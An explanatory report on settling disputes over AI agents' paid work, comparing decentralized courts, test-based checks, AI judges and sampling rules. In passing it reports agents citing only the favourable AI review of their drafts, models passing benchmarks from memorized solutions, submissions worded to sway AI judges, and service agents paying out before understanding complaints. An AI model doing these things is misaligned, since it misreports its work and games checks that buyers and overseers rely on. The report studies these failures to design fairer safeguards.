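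Kleros could handle the $400 dispute if the evidence were simple and the jurors accepted $10 each. But if each juror telephoned the 30 firms for three minutes each, the work would take an hour and a half and pay less than $7 an hour, so jurors would probably trust whatever documents the parties sent. With only $60 at stake over the stale entries, the furniture maker would need a 50 percent chance of winning to break even at Kleros and an 89 percent chance at UMA. ADRP's proposed fee for the $400 job is $40, in the same range as Kleros's in this example, but its judges would have only four hours to decide.

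Both courts are affordable for a $50,000 dispute, but they may be too cheap to prevent abuse. A buyer could hold up the seller's money by risking UMA's $500 bond on a complaint with almost no merit. The bond would have to be $12,500 to make complaining unprofitable for a buyer with less than a 20 percent chance of winning. Three jurors earning $10 each would also be easy to bribe. The parties could afford 31 jurors at $100 each, for a total of $3,100, or about 6 percent of the amount in dispute. They could also afford an ordinary arbitrator, who would have to hear both sides and whose ruling a public court is more likely to enforce.

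### Accepted rulings and correct rulings

Nobody disputes nearly all the answers proposed on Polymarket. Under the newer software, the first proposed answer matched the final one in 99.8 to 99.9 percent of settled cases from September to November 2025. But an undisputed first answer automatically becomes the final answer, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If 0.5 percent of the undisputed answers in Nechepurenko's data were wrong, there would be about 790 wrong answers, and the dispute rate would still be 1 percent.

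Compliance with Kleros's rulings is not evidence of accuracy either, because a smart contract carries out each ruling whether or not the loser thinks it is fair. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured how often Kleros was wrong, and called it a conjecture that its jurors converge on the truth. The 1,500 decided cases do not settle this, because each records only what the jury chose, not whether it was right. For UMA, Wen and colleagues found that AI models agreed with up to 90 percent of final results in disputed markets, but the models and the voters could have made the same mistakes.

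On Polymarket, the lack of a dispute is better evidence that an answer is correct than it would be in a market for agent work. When thousands of traders have money on a question, someone who would lose from a wrong answer is likely to notice it. But only the furniture maker has a reason to check its supplier list, and if it doesn't call the firms before the deadline, a court that works like UMA will record a bad list as accepted.

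## Tests of whether judges can assess an agent's work

Measuring how often a court is right requires comparing its rulings with answers from another source. This is easiest when the job was a calculation, because anyone can repeat it. Code is harder to check, because a software test covers only what its author thought of. For a market report or a list of suppliers, the only available standard may be an expert's opinion.

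### Repeating a calculation

Suppose the furniture maker hires an agent to run a stock-planning program on its sales records, then runs the same program itself and gets a different result from the one the agent reported. If the program has a billion steps and the judge is a smart contract, which incurs a fee for every step it executes, rerunning the whole program would cost far too much. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a method called refereed delegation, which it credits to Canetti and colleagues. With this method, the judge can rerun just one step.

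Each side first commits to digital fingerprints of the program's memory at every step. The two sides agree on the starting point and disagree on the end, so their records must diverge somewhere in between. For a program of a billion steps, they first compare fingerprints at step 500 million. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if they differ, it began in the first. Each further comparison halves the remaining steps. Because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, about 30 rounds isolate one step. The judge carries out that step, which may be as simple as adding two numbers, and rejects the claim of whoever got it wrong.

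A cheat could refuse to answer, so *Dave* (2024), a version for blockchains, makes any party that misses a deadline lose. An honest party whose computer crashes would lose too. Fitting 30 rounds into ADRP's four hours would leave eight minutes per round, enough for software but not for a person. If ten parties report ten different results, the judge may have to repeat the search up to ten times, removing at least one party each time. Anyone who can file false claims cheaply could therefore keep an honest party busy for a long time.

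*opML* (2024) applies the same method to machine-learning programs. It assumes that everyone runs the same program and at least one party is honest. But two honest parties can get different results from the same AI model. Computers round decimals, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips may add up a model's long sums in different orders. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too. Many models also choose words partly at random.

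The search would then end at an unintentional rounding difference, and the judge would penalize the party whose chip rounded differently from the judge's. The parties can prevent this by agreeing in advance on the order of operations and the random numbers, although this may slow the model down. This solution doesn't work for a model that a company offers only as an online service, because neither party can see the steps.

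Even a perfect rerun proves only that the seller ran the agreed program on the agreed data. If the data company's program copied each firm's status from the business register, a rerun would confirm that it made 200 correct copies but wouldn't show that 30 of the firms had closed.

### Tests that reject correct work

A buyer of software usually cares more about what the code does than about which steps it takes. The contract can include acceptance tests, which run the delivered code and compare its behaviour with the buyer's requirements. Under ADRP, software would settle disputes over whether the code meets those requirements. The best evidence on how well such tests work comes from benchmarks that AI companies use to measure their models' programming skills.

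SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model sees the description of a problem and the existing code, and must pass all of the tests without seeing them. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems to weed out bad ones, but poor tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent).

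In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool recognise a certain kind of label in Python code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests required extra work. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

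OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct work makes a problem look hard, so this selection would tend to include such tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16 percent of all 500 would be flawed. The selection would also tend to miss tests that accept bad work, because models pass them.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were classed as broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks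 was tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The AI-assisted review put that figure at 4.1 percent.

A company whose models fail these tests has an interest in blaming them. But the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the whole set, also found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

If a court paid sellers according to tests like these, many honest sellers would go unpaid. In the earlier deposit example, no deposit worked once the chance of a false penalty exceeded 5 percent. Buyers can avoid some of these errors by showing the seller the tests before work starts. A seller who saw the name "get_annotation" would use it or ask why it mattered.

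Visible tests create a different problem, because a seller can do just enough to pass them. Every leading model that OpenAI checked had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions in training and could recite details of them. GPT-5.2 solved one problem whose tests required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, apparently because it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. Similarly, if a marketplace always telephoned the same 20 suppliers, every seller would soon get those 20 right. It would do better to publish the rule and choose the 20 at random after delivery.

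### AI models on Polymarket's disputed questions

No program can calculate the answers to some disputed questions on Polymarket, such as whether Zelensky's jacket and trousers were a suit. Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models with web search would answer such questions the same way Polymarket's own process had. They used 259 disputed questions that had since received a final result. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers counted its majority answer.

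| Model | Agreed with the final result | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71% | 86% |

Neither column measures accuracy, because a model can agree with UMA when UMA is wrong, or give the same wrong answer every time. The study doesn't report the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. If 80 percent of the questions had ended in "no", a model that always answered "no" would have scored higher than both versions of GPT-4o.

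The models may also have seen the results. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before the final decision, but nothing else stopped them from reading later news. Some results may not have come from a vote, because the sample could include questions disputed only once, which Polymarket doesn't normally send to a vote. Newer models might do better, but proving it would require a test with independently checked answers.

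The researchers also asked four models to predict from a question's wording whether anyone would dispute it. Half of the questions in this test had been disputed, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best model was right 57 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting news reports, and are hard to predict from the wording. If the same is true of paid work, an AI model that reads a draft contract may fail to predict that the phrase "up to date" will lead to a dispute.

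### AI judges compared with experts

Experts who have examined the work are a better standard than a vote of token holders. AI judges' agreement with these experts depends heavily on how narrow the question is.

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, collected 200 professional tasks, such as a solar survey of council buildings or a staffing review in a spreadsheet. The tasks have an average of 71 criteria each, which state the expected answer. Three experts and an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, marked the work on 50 tasks. The judge could view the finished pages and run code to inspect the files.

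*GDPval* (2025) asked experts which of several complete pieces of work was better and compared their choices with an automatic grader's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used tasks from the GDPval collection and had an AI judge decide whether an AI system's work was at least as good as an expert's. *LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts and an AI judge mark answers to legal questions against a list of criteria.

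| Source | What the judge decided | AI judge agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Whether work met a precise criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *LexRubric* | Whether a legal answer met a criterion | 79% | Not given |
| *Joules-to-GDP* | Whether AI work matched an expert's | 72% | Not given |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work was better | 66% | 71% |

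The 72 percent comes from only 32 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55 to 84 percent. The contrast between the top and bottom rows is more informative. On whole pieces of work, the automatic grader came within five points of the experts, but the experts disagreed with each other in 29 percent of comparisons, so a court that hired experts instead of using the grader would sometimes get different rulings from different people.

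Even 96 percent is too low for a contract that requires the work to meet every criterion. The AI judge in the study by Singh and colleagues marked as unmet 2.1 percent of the criteria that the experts marked as met. If such errors were independent, flawless work judged on 71 criteria would pass all of them only 22 percent of the time (0.979⁷¹). A contract could instead require a minimum score, so that one mistaken mark doesn't cost the seller the whole payment.

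AI judges do not consistently favour one side. In the same study, the judge was more lenient than the experts, passing 7.1 percent of the criteria that the experts failed. The AI judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) also gave marks 6.4 percentage points higher than people's on average. But in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested answers to questions about legislation, the judge rejected 15 percent of correct answers and accepted only 3 percent of wrong ones. A court would have to test its judge on the kind of work it handles to know whether buyers or sellers bear most of the errors.

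### When the criteria leave something out

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 gave similar marks to the ten answers for which the marking rules covered everything that mattered. There was no rule for marking the other five, which reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive law. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2. None of the models marked them the way the third examiner did.

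A court that saw only the models' marks would think the question was easy. In this case the marks matched the majority view of the three examiners, but three are too few to show what most examiners would think.

Rewriting the criteria doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method for clarifying criteria without human judgements. The method made AI judges agree more with each other, but no more with people. On GenLayer, where a verdict needs a majority of the models, such a rewrite could produce verdicts faster without making them more accurate.

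Most of the work before an agent court would also come from AI, which could affect how well judges assess it. *BenGER* (2026) compared AI and human marks for solutions to German legal problems. By its measure, GPT-5.4 mini could replace a human reviewer for solutions written by people but not for those written by AI models. This is a reason to test judges on agents' work, though the comparison involved too few reviewers to prove that they misjudge it.

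### Judges that favour a position, a style or a relative

Agreement figures can look impressive even if a judge has no skill. Suppose two judges each approve 90 percent of jobs at random. They will both approve 81 percent and both reject 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent of cases without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

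Kappa is 0 for the two random judges and 1 for judges who always agree. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) applied it to 21 AI judges and about 541,000 judgements. On a popular test of which chatbot answer people prefer, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85 percent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Part of that gap may come from ties, which the 85 percent figure leaves out.

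The same researchers also used a test in which each question has one objectively correct answer. The judges scored between 65 and 96 percent on it, so the choice of model matters a lot. Their ranking also changed from test to test. Llama 3.3 came fifth on the preference test and 20th on this one.

Some judges favour an answer because of whether it appears first or second. Qwen 3 8B was very consistent when it judged the same pair again, yet it chose one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no such bias. A court can test for it by presenting the buyer's and seller's evidence in both orders, and can send the case to another judge if the verdict changes.

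Style can also influence a verdict. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review of earlier research, reports that AI judges tend to favour long answers and phrasing like their own. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length in their 21 models, so that bias may have faded. The evidence is less clear on whether judges favour models from their own company. Singh and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, chose an OpenAI model as judge to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI models, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of four models. But a biased judge could still have put Astra last if Astra's work was much worse than the others'.

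Parties may also word their submissions to sway the judge. Yu notes that submissions with no useful content have won high marks through wording alone. A court can limit this by treating everything in a party's file as evidence and never as instructions, and by checking important claims against a source that neither party controls.

Models may judge work better if they argue about it. Yu describes CourtEval, in which one model proposes a mark, another criticizes it and a third defends the work before the first decides. This brought the marks for summaries and conversations closer to those people gave. But giving a judge better evidence may help more than debate. In one comparison on programming tasks, a judge that could inspect each step of an agent's work differed from the majority of human judges 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a judge that saw only the result.

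### Two research papers that experts rejected

An agent can complete every step that a log records and still deliver work the buyer doesn't want. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to powerful computers. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a major conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

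The agents did the engineering almost without help. They repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked data. If a client had refused to pay, the log would have shown a lot of honest work. But the reviewers objected to the papers' small, hand-picked datasets and to conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, a minor fault and the only one an automatic test could have caught.

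The agents also sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. One recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical. A seller in a dispute would have the same reason to quote the most favourable review. The critical reviewers raised many of the experts' objections, but listed them alongside minor complaints, so it was hard to see which were fatal. Because the experts rejected both papers, the study can't show whether these AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

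The experts weren't neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but two research questions are still a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Independent experts might not have given a firmer answer. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference, where two committees judged the same submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. When judges disagree this often, a losing party could win an appeal by luck. In-depth reviews like those in this study also take days, which may be reasonable for a project costing thousands of dollars but not for a $400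 job.

### The 30 stale entries

The supplier list is easier to judge than a research paper, since a judge can often find out by phone whether a firm still trades. But the contract didn't define "up to date". If it meant active in the register, the data company is owed the full $400, but it could also have meant still trading at the listed address.

Telephoning all 200 firms would take ten hours at three minutes per call and cost $300 at $30 an hour, so a seller that charged $400 probably hadn't promised to call everyone. The furniture maker could reply that software makes such calls for much less. The data company's advertisement might settle the matter, for example if it promised "verified" contacts. If nothing does, more AI judges won't reveal what the parties meant, and the judges may all choose the same reading, as they did with the Thai exam.

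If the judge accepts the furniture maker's reading, somebody still has to check that the 30 firms have closed or moved. Nobody disputes the other 170, so they don't need calls. At the same rates, calling all 30 costs $45, when only $60 is at stake.

Calling ten of the 30 at random costs $15. If the furniture maker had falsely listed ten good entries as stale, the chance that all ten calls missed them would be 0.6 percent. If it had falsely listed three, the chance would be 28 percent, but at $2 per entry those three would be worth only $6. The judge would also need a rule for unanswered calls, because a firm that doesn't pick up may still be in business.

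Returning $60 is fairer than a full refund or none if every entry is worth about the same, because the furniture maker then pays for the 170 good entries but not the 30 useless ones. It would be too little if the 30 were the largest suppliers, or if the furniture maker needed a complete list, for example to warn every supplier about a dangerous material.

### Agreeing on criteria, samples and instalments

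A better contract would have specified which source determines whether an entry is up to date, on what date, and how many stale entries the buyer must accept. These terms fit in one sentence for a simple list, but writing them for complex work can cost more than the job. In the study by Singh and colleagues, an expert spent three to eight hours per task assembling the files, producing a model answer and writing the criteria, which would cost $150 to $400 at $50 an hour. A marketplace could spread this cost by writing standard criteria for common jobs, but an unusual job would still need its own.

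The parties could also agree to check a random sample before the money leaves escrow. Suppose six stale entries in a list of 200 are acceptable and 30 are not. The table shows how two sampling rules would treat such lists.

| Rule | Cost of the calls | Good lists wrongly rejected | Bad lists wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 20 firms, reject if 2 or more are stale | $30 | 11% | 16% |
| Call 60 firms, reject if 6 or more are stale | $90 | Less than 0.1% | 6% |

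The larger sample is much fairer to sellers but costs almost a quarter of the price. Checking only sellers who are new or have recently lost a dispute would reduce the average cost, but it would also allow a seller with a good record to start skimping on the work.

Instalments limit how much a buyer can lose at once. The data company could deliver four batches of 50 entries at $100 a batch, and the furniture maker could stop after a bad first batch. The seller might put its best entries first, so entries should be assigned to batches at random. A dispute over one batch would also involve less money, so it would be even less worthwhile to file.

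Research is harder to divide up, but an early review can still help if the client controls it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless one of the agents' own helpers judged that they had explored enough. One project stopped exploring after five hours. A client that wanted to enforce the 48 hours would have needed to keep that approval for itself.

### Splitting the money

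Judges may find it easier to decide how good the work was than whether it was good enough. In *RECITE* (2026), experts and an AI judge compared versions of eligibility criteria. Their agreement, measured with versions of kappa, was 0.69 when they scored from 0 to 4 but only 0.29 when they answered a yes-or-no question. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the version of kappa used for the 0-to-4 scores gives partial credit for near misses, and the second figure is very uncertain. But they fit the supplier list example, where a cutoff can turn a small difference in counts into a large difference in awards. Two judges who count 27 and 30 stale entries would award $54 and $60, while a rule that rejects the list at 28 stale entries would make one of them award nothing and the other the full $400.

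A court could also rule on each demand separately. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps human judges with disputes over car insurance and internet domain names. The system identifies the stronger side but also recommends whether to accept each demand, so both sides can win something. In the furniture maker's case, a judge could order a $60 refund for the stale entries and reject a further claim for the time spent writing to them.

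Judges who can split the money may do so to avoid deciding a dispute. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested AI customer-service agents on simulated complaints about airlines, hotels, shops and other services. The agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and did much better when they had all the customer's information from the start. They were representing companies, not judging disputes, but an AI judge with a short deadline might also award money before it understood the case. If ADRP's judges routinely awarded $60 to anyone who complained about a $400 job, the buyer would make $40 on each complaint after losing $20, half of the filing fee.

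A proportional refund also does little to discourage careless work. The data company would return the $60 it charged for worthless entries only when a buyer complained. If half of its buyers never checked, it would keep an average of $30 per list for stale entries. Raising the deduction from $2 to $4 per stale entry would remove that profit, but it would also double an honest seller's loss from a wrong ruling.
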